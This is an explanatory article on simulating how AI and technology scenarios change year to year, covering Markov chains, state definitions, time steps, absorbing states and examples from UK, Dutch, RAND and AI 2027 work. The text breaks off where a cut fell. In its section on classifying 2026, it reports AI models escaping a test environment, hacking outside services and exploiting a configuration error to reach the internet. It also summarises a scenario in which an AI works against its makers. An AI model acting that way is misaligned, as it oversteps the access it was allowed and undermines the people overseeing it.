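# Simulating how future scenarios change from year to year: methods, state-dependent rules and validation for models of transformative technology

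## What it means for a scenario to change during a simulation

A scenario is a description of one way the future could go, such as continued progress in artificial intelligence (AI) with strong regulation. When analysts cannot forecast one outcome with any confidence, they write a small set of scenarios and ask how a plan would fare in each. Climate researchers have worked this way since the 1980s, and governments now do the same for AI. In most of these studies, the analyst picks one scenario at the start and keeps it, so a world that begins with slow progress has slow progress throughout. In a smaller body of work, the world can move between scenarios as simulated years pass. For example, progress might stall for three years, resume after a breakthrough, and then be limited by a treaty.

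A simulation advances in time steps, often of one year. A simulated world's state is the scenario it is in during a given step, and its path is the sequence of states it passes through. In a model with three states, Slowed, Continued and Take-off, one world might go through Continued, Continued, Slowed, Slowed and Take-off over five years, while another stays in Continued throughout. A transition probability is the chance of moving from one state to another in one time step, for instance from Slowed to Continued within a year. For any given state, the probabilities of staying there and of every possible move to another state add up to 100%.

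Many such models also simplify by assuming the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present one. A world that entered Slowed last year then has the same chance of leaving it as a world that has been there for ten years. This assumption is doubtful for many real technologies, but it reduces the number of probabilities a modeller has to supply.

### Six years of slow and fast progress

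An invented example shows how much a simulation's results depend on whether the scenario can change. Suppose that a measure of AI capability doubles in a slow year and quadruples in a fast one, and that slow and fast are equally likely.

Suppose capability doubles in a slow year and quadruples in a fast one. If one coin toss determines the pace for all six years, capability grows either 64-fold or 4,096-fold, with a 50% chance of each. If a new toss determines the pace each year, fast and slow years mostly offset one another. The middle result, 512-fold growth from three fast years and three slow ones, has a 31% chance, and each extreme has a chance of only about 1.6%. If a toss determines the first year's pace and each later year has a 90% chance of repeating the pace of the year before, each extreme has a chance of about 30%, and the five results between them have a chance of about 8% each.

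| How the pace is set | 64-fold | 512-fold | 4,096-fold | 1,000-fold or more | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One toss for all six years | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 2,080-fold |
| A new toss every year | 1.6% | 31% | 1.6% | 34% | 729-fold |
| One toss, then a 90% chance of repeating last year | 30% | 8% | 30% | 46% | about 1,550-fold |

In every row, any single year has a 50% chance of being fast, so asking experts only about the odds for 2029 would not distinguish the rows. They differ only in the chance that a year repeats the previous year's pace, which is 100% in the top row, 50% in the middle row and 90% in the bottom row. Holding a scenario fixed therefore assumes that every transition probability between different states is zero, and analysts seldom defend this assumption.

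Letting the scenario change every year can also mislead. A planner who relies on the middle row will dismiss 4,096-fold growth as extremely unlikely, but its probability would be nearly one in three if each year had a 90% chance of repeating the previous one.

The order of fast and slow years matters, as well as how many there are of each. Capability grows 512-fold whether three fast years come before three slow ones or after them. But if a safeguard fails once capability has grown 64-fold, it fails in year three when the fast years come first and in year five when the slow years come first. A study that compares only the results at year six would not show this difference.

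The assumptions also give different forecasts from the same history. After three fast years in a row, the probability that the fourth will be fast is 100% under the single toss, 50% under yearly tosses and 90% under the 90% rule.

Six years with two possible paces give only 64 sequences, few enough to list by hand, but three states over twenty years give about 3.5 billion. Modellers usually use Monte Carlo simulation instead, running a model many times with random draws and counting how often each result occurs. In 10,000 runs, a result with a 1 in 64 chance should appear about 156 times, give or take about a dozen. More runs shrink that error but don't correct wrong inputs. If the true chance of repeating last year's pace were 70%, each extreme, with all six years at the same pace, would have a chance of about 8%. A modeller who entered 90% would get about 30%, however many runs they did.

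### The UK government's scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science says it expects the world to move between the five scenarios in its *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026). It built them by combining different outcomes for six uncertainties, including capability, security and adoption, and grouped them into three trajectories by whether AI progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030.

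Progress slows in two of the scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, adoption is limited and the disruption is mild. In Open Frontier, freely downloadable models come close to the best closed ones, and misuse spreads with them. Progress continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy. People still take part in most tasks in Augmented Growth, and many new jobs appear, while in Transformation Economy AI pushes people out of most tasks. In the last scenario, Take-Off, AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks while developers neglect safety.

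The office warns that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive, and that the real future "could transition from 1 into others". It treats estimates of likelihood as out of scope, so it gives no odds for these transitions. The methodology chapter describes how the office built the scenarios but includes no procedure for moving a world from one to another.

The stories still include changes of pace. Progress slows after 2028 in Slow Burn, as developers run short of computing power and specialised data and reach the limits of current designs, and in Open Frontier, because geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the decisive capabilities arrive from 2029 onwards. Year by year, Slow Burn is therefore already a path, with several years of continued progress followed by a slowdown. In its outlook to 2040, developers will probably keep looking for new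 designs that depend less on scale, and the office thinks slower progress could make it more likely that a sudden breakthrough later catches institutions off guard. Such a breakthrough would be a move out of Slowed with a stated cause but no date or probability.

The reason for the omission is that the office wants departments to stress-test policies, and it holds that calculating probabilities cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. That seems right for a question such as whether the benefits system would cope with Transformation Economy in 2030, since the test needs a vivid description of that world but no probabilities. The approach works less well for questions about change over time, such as how long a department would have between the first signs of mass displacement and its full effect, or whether a rule written for Slow Burn would do harm if the world left Slow Burn in 2031. Anyone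 who takes Slow Burn as the backdrop for a plan running to 2040 is in effect assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the world will stay in that scenario throughout, as in the invented example with the single coin toss.

### End-point and transient scenarios in Dutch water planning

Planners of flood defences ran into the same difficulty earlier and have worked on it in more detail. *Transient scenarios for robust climate change adaptation* (Haasnoot, Schellekens and colleagues, 2015) observes that most scenarios for local climate adaptation are static, giving the climate and the economy of one or two future years, typically 2050 and 2100. It calls these end-point scenarios. A transient scenario, by contrast, is a time series in which dry years, floods and quiet decades occur in a definite order.

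Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues (2012) first tried the approach on an invented stretch of river in *Exploring pathways for sustainable water management in river deltas*. They took three climate futures (no change, and warming of 1°C or 2°C by 2100) and generated ten sequences of weather for each, which made 30 transient scenarios of 100 years. They used a deliberately simple model to convert each year's river flow into water levels, dike failures and damage, and recorded a "sell-by date" for each policy, when it stopped meeting its target. A flood policy reached this date when accumulated damage passed 2.5 billion euros, and a shipping policy when the river was unnavigable more than 2% of the time for four years running. Small-scale dredging passed the shipping test for the whole century in the two milder climates but failed after roughly 77 to 86 years in the warmest. The swings from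 year to year were large compared with the climate trend, and they concluded that natural variability could matter at least as much as climate change for decisions about water.

The 2015 study applied the idea to a real lake, the IJsselmeer, which drains by gravity into the Wadden Sea at low tide. A rising sea leaves the lake fewer hours to drain, and wetter winters add more water. The study counted the present flood policy as failed after one large rise in the lake's level or three smaller ones within a few years. In the median run, the policy failed after about 55 years with no climate change, about 30 years with moderate warming and about 25 years with strong warming.

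An end-point study for 2100 can show whether the policy copes with the conditions of 2100, but not when it will fail or how widely the possible dates are spread. Earlier studies had estimated the date by working out how much sea-level rise a policy could withstand and reading the year off a straight line between today and the end point. That method is reasonable for a slow, steady rise but poor for floods, which may come twice in five years and then not again for forty. Even in a stable climate, the policy fails within the century in the median run, because a bad enough spell of high water eventually occurs.

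Haasnoot and colleagues also tested transient scenarios on students and water professionals, showing them one 100-year record of river flow in 25-year instalments. Up to 2050 almost nobody wanted to act. Two peak flows appeared before 2075, and everyone wanted to act at once. The last 25 years passed without a peak, and some participants concluded that they had spent the money too late or on the wrong thing. In a simulation game, a policy analyst who had seen two quiet periods of 25 years said that no measures were needed, just before two floods arrived. Like real planners, participants saw only one path. They kept looking for a trend in it and could not tell whether climate change was driving it.

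The ensemble of paths helped identify better evidence of change. Under strong warming, average dry-season flow had left the range of the no-change runs by 2024 in half of the simulated worlds. Ten-year peak flows, which people watch, took until 2050 to do the same.

In the Dutch work, each run kept the same climate scenario for the whole century, so a world of moderate warming never became one of strong warming. The transient method added time, the order of events and chance within that fixed scenario. The 2012 study came closer to simulating a change of scenario in its treatment of social attitudes. Haasnoot and colleagues noted that Dutch attitudes had moved from controlling rivers towards protecting them after a series of events, including a 1986 factory fire that killed fish over a wide area. They found that the public's tolerance for damage shifted sell-by dates more than the choice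 of climate scenario did. But they compared the different attitudes side by side and left simulating a change of attitude partway through a run to later work.

### When the world changes and when the planner's belief does

A change in the world's scenario is easily confused with an observer's discovery of which scenario the world was in all along. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise decision-makers to set observable triggers for revising their assumptions. Their examples are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They argue that either event should make planners revise the assumptions behind scenarios in which powerful AI arrives late.

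A trigger like this works under both readings. In the single-toss world of the invented example, the pace is set at the start, so three fast years reveal it and a planner who switches assumptions never needs to switch back. Under the 90% rule, the same three years justify nearly the same confidence about next year, but the planner has to keep watching because each further year has a 10% chance of a reversal. Planners can use a list of triggers to decide when to look again, but a simulation needs an estimate of how often the scenario is likely to change, which the list doesn't provide.

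### Stories that branch

Some recent work on AI falls between fixed scenarios and fully evolving ones. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story about an invented company whose AI systems take over the company's research. The story is concrete enough for others to check its accuracy later. It follows one storyline until October 2027, when evidence leaks that the company's strongest system is working against its makers, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to continue. *AI 2027* gives two endings from that point, a "race" if the committee continues and a "slowdown" if it does not.

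They wrote the race ending first, one period at a time, following what seemed most plausible to them. Then they returned to the branching point and wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control from there. Because the two endings had different purposes, they don't show how likely each outcome is, or imply that the two are equally likely. The writers also explored many other branches.

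Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, used forks more systematically. Their five scenarios run year by year, and their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, counts two paths for each on the study's overview page, or ten endings in all. In the scenario called The Plateau, progress stalls through 2026, and the leading company stakes everything on a training run with five times the computing power of any public model. If the run disappoints, investors pull out and a quieter period of useful, modest AI follows. If it succeeds, rivals soon match it, hackers strip the safeguards from a freely available version, and a wave of automated crime begins. This second ending is the kind of late surprise that the UK office imagines for Slow Burn. It takes the world off the plateau by the end of 2027, though the scenario keeps its name.

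A branching story explains why the world changes, which a bare transition probability does not, so readers can dispute the explanation. But the change happens only once, on a date the author chose, and each ending then follows a single path. In a simulation, the world can switch scenarios in any year, more than once, and can switch back. To convert The Plateau into a simulation, a modeller would have to assign a probability to the training run's success and decide whether, if it fails in 2027, another company can try again in 2028.

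## Choosing the states, the time step and the end points

A modeller has to define the plateau before assigning a probability to leaving it. The definition has to be more precise than it would in a story, because a simulation puts every world in exactly one state at each step. Anyone who later compares the simulation with events also has to work out which state the real world was in.

In a usable set of states, every year must belong to exactly one state. Each state needs an observable sign that a person can look up once the year is over, and two people who look it up separately should reach the same answer.

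Numerical thresholds help define the three states Slowed, Continued and Take-off, since one reader may otherwise judge progress by test scores and another by lost jobs. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI systems into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For example, a year could count as Slowed if the best score rises by less than half that amount (under 7 points), Take-off if it rises by more than twice that amount (over 28 points), and Continued otherwise. Every year then falls into exactly one state, which anyone can check against Epoch's table.

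The rule still depends on which pace the modeller takes as normal. Over 2024 the best score rose from 126.2 to 142.7, which makes 2024 a Continued year. But Epoch AI puts the pace of models without step-by-step reasoning at only 6 points a year. A modeller who took that as normal would set the Take-off line at 12 points and count 2024 as a Take-off. The date of the change is also uncertain. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI places a 90% speed-up of its index in April 2024, and a 40% speed-up in October 2024 on a measure from METR, a research group that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. The two dates fall in the same year but in different quarters.

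Assigning years to the wrong state can create transitions that never happened. Suppose the world stays in the Continued state for decades, but an analyst mislabels one year in ten, at random, as Slowed. The estimated chance of moving from Continued to Slowed will then be 10% a year, and the estimated chance of moving back a year later will be 90%.

Raw agreement between readers can also be misleading because some of it happens by chance. If two readers each call 80% of years Continued, 10% Slowed and 10% Take-off, they would be expected to agree on 66% of years even if they assigned labels at random in those proportions. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Agreement on 90% of years gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66), or about 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

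### How 32 futures became five

The UK's AI scenarios were developed carefully, but for a different purpose. The Government Office for Science made the original set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. It picked five critical uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and gave each two plausible but extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations.

The team then tested each outcome against every other and removed combinations that were implausible or incoherent. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 40 pairs to judge, and each pair occurs in eight of the 32 combinations, so ruling out one pair removes a quarter of the list. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office separated job losses from adoption, which brought the number of uncertainties to six, and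 scored each from 1 to 5. The Slow Burn scenario, for example, scores 1 on capability and 4 on security.

The vote removed eight futures that had already passed the check for coherence. The remaining five contrasting scenarios are enough for a stress test, but a simulation that reached one of the eight would have no state to represent it. The office itself describes one such gap. In its scenarios, higher capability generally brings higher adoption, but the office accepts that costs, laws or culture could keep adoption low even as capability advances. The five scenarios also fail the overlap test because they are not mutually exclusive.

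Its three broader trajectories come closer to passing, because they sort futures by capability alone. However, they are named for the speed of progress (slowed, continued, taken off) but defined by the level that AI reaches by 2030, from outperforming humans at a minority of cognitive tasks to outperforming experts at virtually all of them. If AI reached expert level in 2029 and stopped improving in 2031, that world would then be in Take-off by level but in Slowed by speed. The choice between level and speed also affects how long a state lasts. Capability seldom falls, so a world that enters Take-off by level will probably stay there, whereas a burst of speed can end within a year. The illustrative rule above uses speed.

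### The price of more states

A modeller can close gaps by adding states, but the number of probabilities grows quickly. A transition matrix is the table of all transition probabilities, with one row for each starting state. Each row must add up to 100%, so a model with k states needs k − 1 probabilities per row, or k(k − 1) in total.

| Number of states | Free probabilities | An example of this size |
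|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | Slowed, Continued and Take-off |
| 5 | 20 | The final UK scenarios |
| 13 | 156 | The coherent UK combinations of 2023 |
| 32 | 992 | All the UK combinations of 2023 |
| 64 | 4,032 | Two extreme outcomes for each of six factors |

Twenty years of history contain only 19 year-to-year transitions, fewer than the probabilities a five-state model needs. Experts can't supply the missing probabilities for the larger tables, because one expert answering a question per minute would need 67 hours to provide 4,032 of them.

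Merging states leaves fewer numbers to estimate but can hide important differences. A ceasefire might revive progress in Open Frontier, where conflict caused the slowdown, but do nothing in Slow Burn, where developers ran into technical limits. Suppose half the worlds in a merged Slowed state have a 5% chance of leaving each year and half have a 25% chance. The average chance of leaving is 15% in the first year. After ten years most of the quick leavers have gone, and the average among the remaining worlds is below 7%. The merged state breaks the Markov property because the average chance of leaving depends on how long the worlds have been there, even though each world's own chance stays the same.

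### Which state was 2026 in?

The events of 2026 are a good exercise in classifying states. In July, OpenAI's AI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the company said that "we temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", and its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued.

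In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Late that month OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization".

The illustrative index rule does not label the world Slowed at the end of September, although a reader could fairly have done so, using the company's own word. The best score was 155.1 at the end of 2025 and 162.5 on 9 June 2026, so the year's rise had already passed the 7-point line before the July attack. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Epoch's Lee, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in September. That is a rise of about 11 points in nine months, close to the existing trend.

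These scores are less exact than they look. Epoch's trend table gives the model GPT-5.6 Sol 161.1, and Lee gives it 162. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) changed the method to give better-justified estimates of uncertainty, and this change may explain such differences. Raising or lowering the score by one point would still leave 2026 in the Continued state.

The index would have missed the pause in any case. At 14 points a year, a complete two-week halt would hold the index back by about half a point, while Epoch's 90% interval for the June record holder, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, is more than six points wide. The index also covers only finished models, so the effects of a pause in training would not appear until months later. A modeller who wants to capture such events needs a different indicator, such as whether the leading companies' largest training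 runs are under way.

Later events support the label Continued. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training restarted on 1 October, after OpenAI had barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out. OpenAI disclosed the restart only on 23 October, so a reader who labelled the month in its first three weeks would have mislabelled it. Nearly two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) described the pause as brief. A fourth state called Paused would capture one company slowing for some weeks and then resuming, but it would raise the number of free probabilities from 6 to 12.

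Readers disagree more about whether 2026 was close to Take-off. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but says that people remain central to the work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam finds that the length of task on which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's tests imply. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch's Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest index scores.

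A further sign is how much AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that METR estimated a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3. Anthropic nevertheless judged that its latest model had not crossed the company's relevant safety threshold, and thezvi objects strongly. METR's estimate concerned an unreleased internal model, which may explain part of the gap. Because such judgements can be disputed, a modeller should fix the sign and the threshold before the year begins, and should not rely on a company with a stake in the answer to decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

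### Years or months

A transition probability always refers to a particular length of time. Suppose a world has a 10% chance each year of moving to the only other state, from which it cannot return. The equivalent monthly chance is 0.87%, because a 99.13% chance of staying put in each of twelve months gives a 90% chance of staying put all year. Dividing 10% by twelve gives 0.83%, which compounds to only 9.6% over the year. The error grows with larger probabilities. A yearly chance of 60% is equivalent to 7.4% a month, while division gives 5% a month, or 46% over the year.

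When a world can move more than once, there may be no monthly matrix that exactly reproduces the annual one. An invented example has three states: no talks, talks, and a lasting treaty. Each year, a world without talks has a 10% chance of starting them, and a world with talks has a 10% chance of concluding a treaty. An expert adds that no world goes from no talks to a treaty within a single year. No monthly matrix reproduces these numbers, because if both moves can happen in any month, about 0.5% of worlds that start the year without talks will have a treaty by the end of it. The expert had a minimum delay in mind, and a model with the Markov property can't enforce one unless the modeller adds extra states for the stages of the talks.

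The mismatch can be larger. Suppose that, from either of two states, there is a 60% chance of being in the other state a year later. No monthly matrix gives this result, because twelve monthly steps with the same switching probability in both directions leave at most a 50% chance of ending in the other state.

Yearly steps look coarse for AI. The Government Office for Science, citing METR, says that the length of software task that leading models complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. At a steady rate, that is a doubling about every three months, or a 15-fold increase in a year. If a world entered Take-off in February and a treaty slowed it by November, a yearly model would record only the slowdown. Any rule that triggers during Take-off, such as the failure of a safeguard, would never apply.

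Very short steps have the opposite problem, because the signs arrive too rarely. Epoch's table lists 13 record scores between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average. No model set a record between 17 December 2024 and 31 March 2025, so someone judging the state each month would have marked January and February 2025 as Slowed, even though the trend was steady. The trend adds only about 1.2 points a month, far less than the uncertainty in a single score.

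A reasonable compromise is to use two time steps, updating capability every month but letting the state change only once a quarter or once a year. Modellers who choose quarters should still ask experts for yearly probabilities and convert them, since few people have a feel for the difference between 2% and 3%. For a single one-way move, a 10% yearly chance becomes 2.6% a quarter.

### Where a simulation ends

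Changes of state matter more the later a simulation ends. With an illustrative 10% yearly chance of leaving the first state, 66% of worlds starting in 2026 have never left it by 2030, after four steps, but only 8% by 2050, after 24 steps. Holding a scenario fixed is therefore a tolerable simplification for a plan that ends in 2030 but a poor one if the plan runs to 2050.

An absorbing state is one that a simulated world never leaves. Some modellers make a state absorbing only to record when worlds first reach it. For example, they can stop each run when Take-off first happens and record the year. This is a sound way to date the first Take-off, but it doesn't show how many worlds are still in Take-off twenty years later.

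Making a state absorbing assumes that no world ever leaves it, which is a strong claim. If 2% of the worlds outside the state enter it each year, it holds 64% of all worlds after 50 years, and it will eventually hold nearly all of them however small the yearly chance of entry. If worlds in the state also have a 5% yearly chance of leaving, the share after 50 years is 28%. Setting the chance of leaving to zero therefore determines most of the long-run result, even if the modeller gave that choice little thought.

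Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises two scenarios that make this commitment, one by Kasirzadeh and one by Kulveit and colleagues, in which gradual harm from AI ends in a decline that people can't reverse. In his view, they include only feedback that worsens the risks and leave out feedback that would hinder them, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He lists social mechanisms that could redirect such a path, including protest movements and counter-movements, countries that adopt AI at different speeds, and people's tendency to resist pressure. He also argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social rupture before the technology arrives, just as a false rumour can ruin a bank when its customers rush to withdraw their money. As a result, trajectories may "branch, reverse, or undergo discontinuous shifts".

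Jedlička makes a good case against setting every chance of return to zero, but he gives no rates. One of the mechanisms he lists, lock-in, also makes reversal harder. Reversal depends largely on whether people can still push back. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, AI ends up running a country without democratic participation, and protest might achieve little there. A modeller can represent this disagreement with a chance of return that starts well above zero and shrinks the longer a world stays in the same state. Only outcomes such as human extinction justify a chance of exactly zero.

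### A blog's six-state simulation

A March 2025 post on the personal blog asentientai simulates four worlds between 2025 and 2050, which differ in whether progress is slow or sudden and whether regulation is coordinated or fragmented. In each world, society moves between six states: Emergence, Acceleration, Normalization, Pushback, Domination and Collapse/Convergence. The simulation counts how often artificial general intelligence (AGI) appears, using thresholds such as AI that improves itself and replaces human decision-makers in core domains.

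The author gives each state an observable sign, which the UK office does not do for its scenarios, and lists the model's limitations. But the signs overlap. Acceleration requires investment in AI to double over five years, Normalization requires most economies to adopt formal AI regulation, Pushback requires documented resistance, moratoriums or bans, and Domination requires AI in defence, finance and infrastructure. All four signs could hold in the same year, and the post gives no rule for choosing between the states when they do.

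The sixth state, "systemic failure or post-human fusion", combines opposite outcomes, one in which civilisation breaks down and one in which people merge with their machines. If 30% of runs ended in this state, a planner could not tell how many had ended in breakdown.

AGI appears by 2050 in 95.3% of runs in the world with sudden progress and fragmented regulation, and in 59.8% in the world with slow progress and strong regulation. The average time to its arrival is 6.3 years in the first world and 13.1 in the second, but the earliest arrival is 2028 in all four worlds. The author mentions "time-gating on advanced transitions", meaning rules that forbid certain moves before a set date, and such a rule is the most likely reason for the identical dates. It is also possible that reaching AGI from a 2025 start takes at least three yearly moves, and that at least one run in each world made them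 without delay. Either way, 2028 is the first year in which the rules allow AGI, so the simulation provides no evidence that AGI could arrive then.

Six states and four worlds require 120 free probabilities. The post describes its matrices as published and justified by historical trends or expert judgement, but it includes none of them, so readers can't check the percentages. It also acknowledges that the strength of governance stays fixed in each world for all 25 years. A world can therefore enter Pushback, with its moratoriums and bans, and still have regulation as fragmented as it was at the start.

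## Moving between states at constant yearly odds

The simplest way to simulate changing scenarios is with a Markov chain, which applies the same transition matrix every year. Next year's state depends only on the current state, which is called the Markov property. The three-state example needs only six free probabilities, so its whole matrix fits in a small table. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

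| State this year | Slowed next year | Continued next year | Take-off next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Continued | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Take-off | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The world starts in Continued. Take-off is absorbing, so the example dates the first Take-off and ignores any later return to slower progress.

### The first years by hand

The Continued row gives the odds after one year: 10% Slowed, 80% Continued and 10% Take-off.

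A world has an 18% chance of being in Take-off after two years. It has a 10% chance of entering in year 1 and an 8% chance (80% × 10%) of staying in Continued during year 1 and entering in year 2. Worlds that slowed in year 1 add nothing to this total, because the matrix has no direct move from Slowed to Take-off. The same reasoning gives 16% for Slowed (10% × 80% plus 80% × 10%) and 66% for Continued (80% × 80% plus 10% × 20%).

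The same calculation applies in every later year. The Take-off share grows by a tenth of the previous year's Continued share, so in year 3 it rises by 6.6 points to 24.6%.

| Year | Slowed | Continued | Take-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| 2 | 16% | 66% | 18% |
| 3 | 19.4% | 56.0% | 24.6% |
| 5 | 21.8% | 43.2% | 35.1% |
| 10 | 18.8% | 28.1% | 53.1% |

The overall odds of entering Take-off fall over time even though the odds in each state are constant. Among worlds that have not yet reached Take-off, 10% enter it in year 1, 8.9% in year 2 and about 6% in year 10, because a growing share of the remaining worlds are in Slowed. Someone who recorded only whether Take-off had happened might conclude that the world was becoming safer, although the matrix had not changed.

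Half of the worlds reach Take-off by year 9, but the average wait is 15 years (ten in Continued and five in Slowed) because a minority of worlds wait for decades.

### Multiplying matrices and drawing random numbers

Matrix multiplication does the same sums for every starting state at once. To find the two-year chance of going from Continued to Take-off, a modeller multiplies each entry in the Continued row by the matching entry in the Take-off column and adds the results: 10% × 0% + 80% × 10% + 10% × 100% = 18%. Doing this for each row and column gives a two-year matrix, which also shows a 2% chance of going from Slowed to Take-off. Multiplying the two-year matrix by itself gives the four-year matrix, where the chance of going from Continued to Take-off is 30.2%. In the ten-year matrix, the chance of Take-off is 53.1% from Continued and 34.3% from Slowed.

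A Monte Carlo simulation reaches the same figures by following one world at a time. Each year the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. A world in Continued moves to Slowed if the number is below 0.1, moves to Take-off if it is above 0.9, and otherwise stays in Continued. A world in Slowed returns to Continued if the number is above 0.8. For a world that starts in Continued, the draws 0.43, 0.07, 0.85, 0.31 and 0.96 produce the path Continued, Slowed, Continued, Continued, Take-off.

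That path has a probability of 80% × 10% × 20% × 80% × 10%, or 0.128%, so about 13 runs in 10,000 should follow it. The matrix adds up the exact probabilities of all paths that end in Take-off, while the simulation counts how often such paths occur. In 10,000 runs, about 5,310 should be in Take-off by year 10, give or take 50.

For an example this small, the matrix is faster and gives exact results. Simulation is better when the model must also track something that has no row in the matrix, such as a shrinking stock of resources.

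### Rates instead of yearly odds

In a continuous-time Markov chain, a world can move between states at any moment, so the modeller supplies rates instead of yearly probabilities. A rate is the chance of a move during a very short interval, divided by the length of the interval. With a single possible move at a constant rate λ, the chance that it has happened by time t is 1 − e^(−λt). With several states, the modeller puts the rates in a matrix Q, sets each diagonal entry so that its row adds up to zero, and calculates all the probabilities for time t from the matrix exponential e^(Qt). This exponential is the limit, as the steps get shorter, of multiplying together the transition matrices for every step up to time t.

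Insurers and epidemiologists use such models routinely. A standard teaching case has three states (Healthy, Sick and Dead) and four rates, for falling ill, recovering, dying while healthy and dying while sick. Death is absorbing, but a patient can move between the other two states any number of times. Because older patients die at higher rates, practitioners usually let the rates change with age.

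The three-state AI example changes little in continuous time. With yearly rates of 0.2 from Slowed to Continued and 0.1 for each move out of Continued, 52.0% of worlds reach Take-off within ten years, against 53.1% with yearly steps. The main difference is that 0.9% of worlds that start a year in Slowed now pass through Continued and reach Take-off within that year.

Rates are most useful when several dangers compete. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates the chance that each of several dangers will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) within 100 years. He puts the chance at 10% for AI that does not share human aims, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. At a constant rate, 10% a century is about 0.105% a year, and 1 in 30 is about 0.034% a year.

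Suppose each of Ord's estimates is the chance that a danger would strike this century if no other struck first. The yearly rates then add up to about 0.197%, which gives a total risk of 17.8% over the century. Adding his percentages gives 19% because that sum counts some worlds twice. AI causes the catastrophe in 9.6% of worlds rather than 10%, since something else sometimes happens first. Removing AI risk would lower the total by 9.1 percentage points, because some of the spared worlds would suffer another catastrophe later in the century.

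In yearly models, too, the chance of leaving a state by one exit depends on the odds of the others. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes a constant chance each period that the world leaves its present era, for instance because transformative AI arrives. In the basic model, biological catastrophes do harm in the year they strike but never change that chance. An extended version adds an annual probability of an event so severe that the new era never comes. With illustrative odds of 2% a year for the new era and 0.1% a year for such an event, about 95% of worlds would reach the new era.

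### Civilisation after a catastrophe

*Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, by a writer who posts under the name Arepo, explains two calculators for estimating how much a nuclear war that destroyed modern industry but left survivors would reduce humanity's long-run prospects. The simple calculator runs in a web browser, while users must run the full one on their own computers. The states are levels of civilisation. Preindustrial and industrial societies come before a "time of perils", in which people can build weapons that could wreck civilisation but have no self-sustaining settlements away from Earth. A multiplanetary civilisation has at least two separate settlements. Extinction and a secure interstellar civilisation are absorbing states.

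In the simpler, cyclical model, a civilisation in its time of perils may become multiplanetary, go extinct or fall back to an earlier level, and a fallen civilisation may advance again. The simple calculator gives today's time of perils its own odds but uses a single set for all later ones, however many collapses came before.

Suppose a civilisation like today's has a 50% chance of becoming interstellar, a 20% chance of extinction and a 30% chance of collapse, and that 90% of collapsed civilisations recover and face the same odds again. Let x be its overall chance of eventually becoming interstellar. Then x = 50% + 30% × 90% × x, so x is about 68%. A civilisation that has just collapsed has 90% of that chance, or about 62%, so collapse reduces the chance of becoming interstellar by only a tenth as much as extinction does.

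That conclusion depends heavily on the odds staying the same. Suppose the first civilisation uses up the easily mined fuel and metals, and every rebuilt one has only a 25% chance of becoming interstellar, with a 45% chance of extinction. Today's chance of success falls to 59%, and the chance after a collapse to 31%. In that case, a collapse lowers the chance of success 48% as much as extinction does.

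Arepo's more complex models allow for this by counting the catastrophes so far, so that "industrial, after two collapses" is a different state from "industrial, after one", and each count can have its own odds. The fullest version also counts settlements on other planets and years of technological progress within a time of perils, some of which a war or depression can undo. Adding counters preserves the Markov property because the state includes the relevant history, but it greatly enlarges the model. The full calculator needs about 65 parameters and can take several minutes to produce one set of results.

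The table gives Arepo's results from the simple calculator, two sets from the full one, and a set based on David Denkenberger's estimates. Denkenberger co-founded ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters. Arepo warns that the inputs are rough guesses and cautions against taking any single output too seriously.

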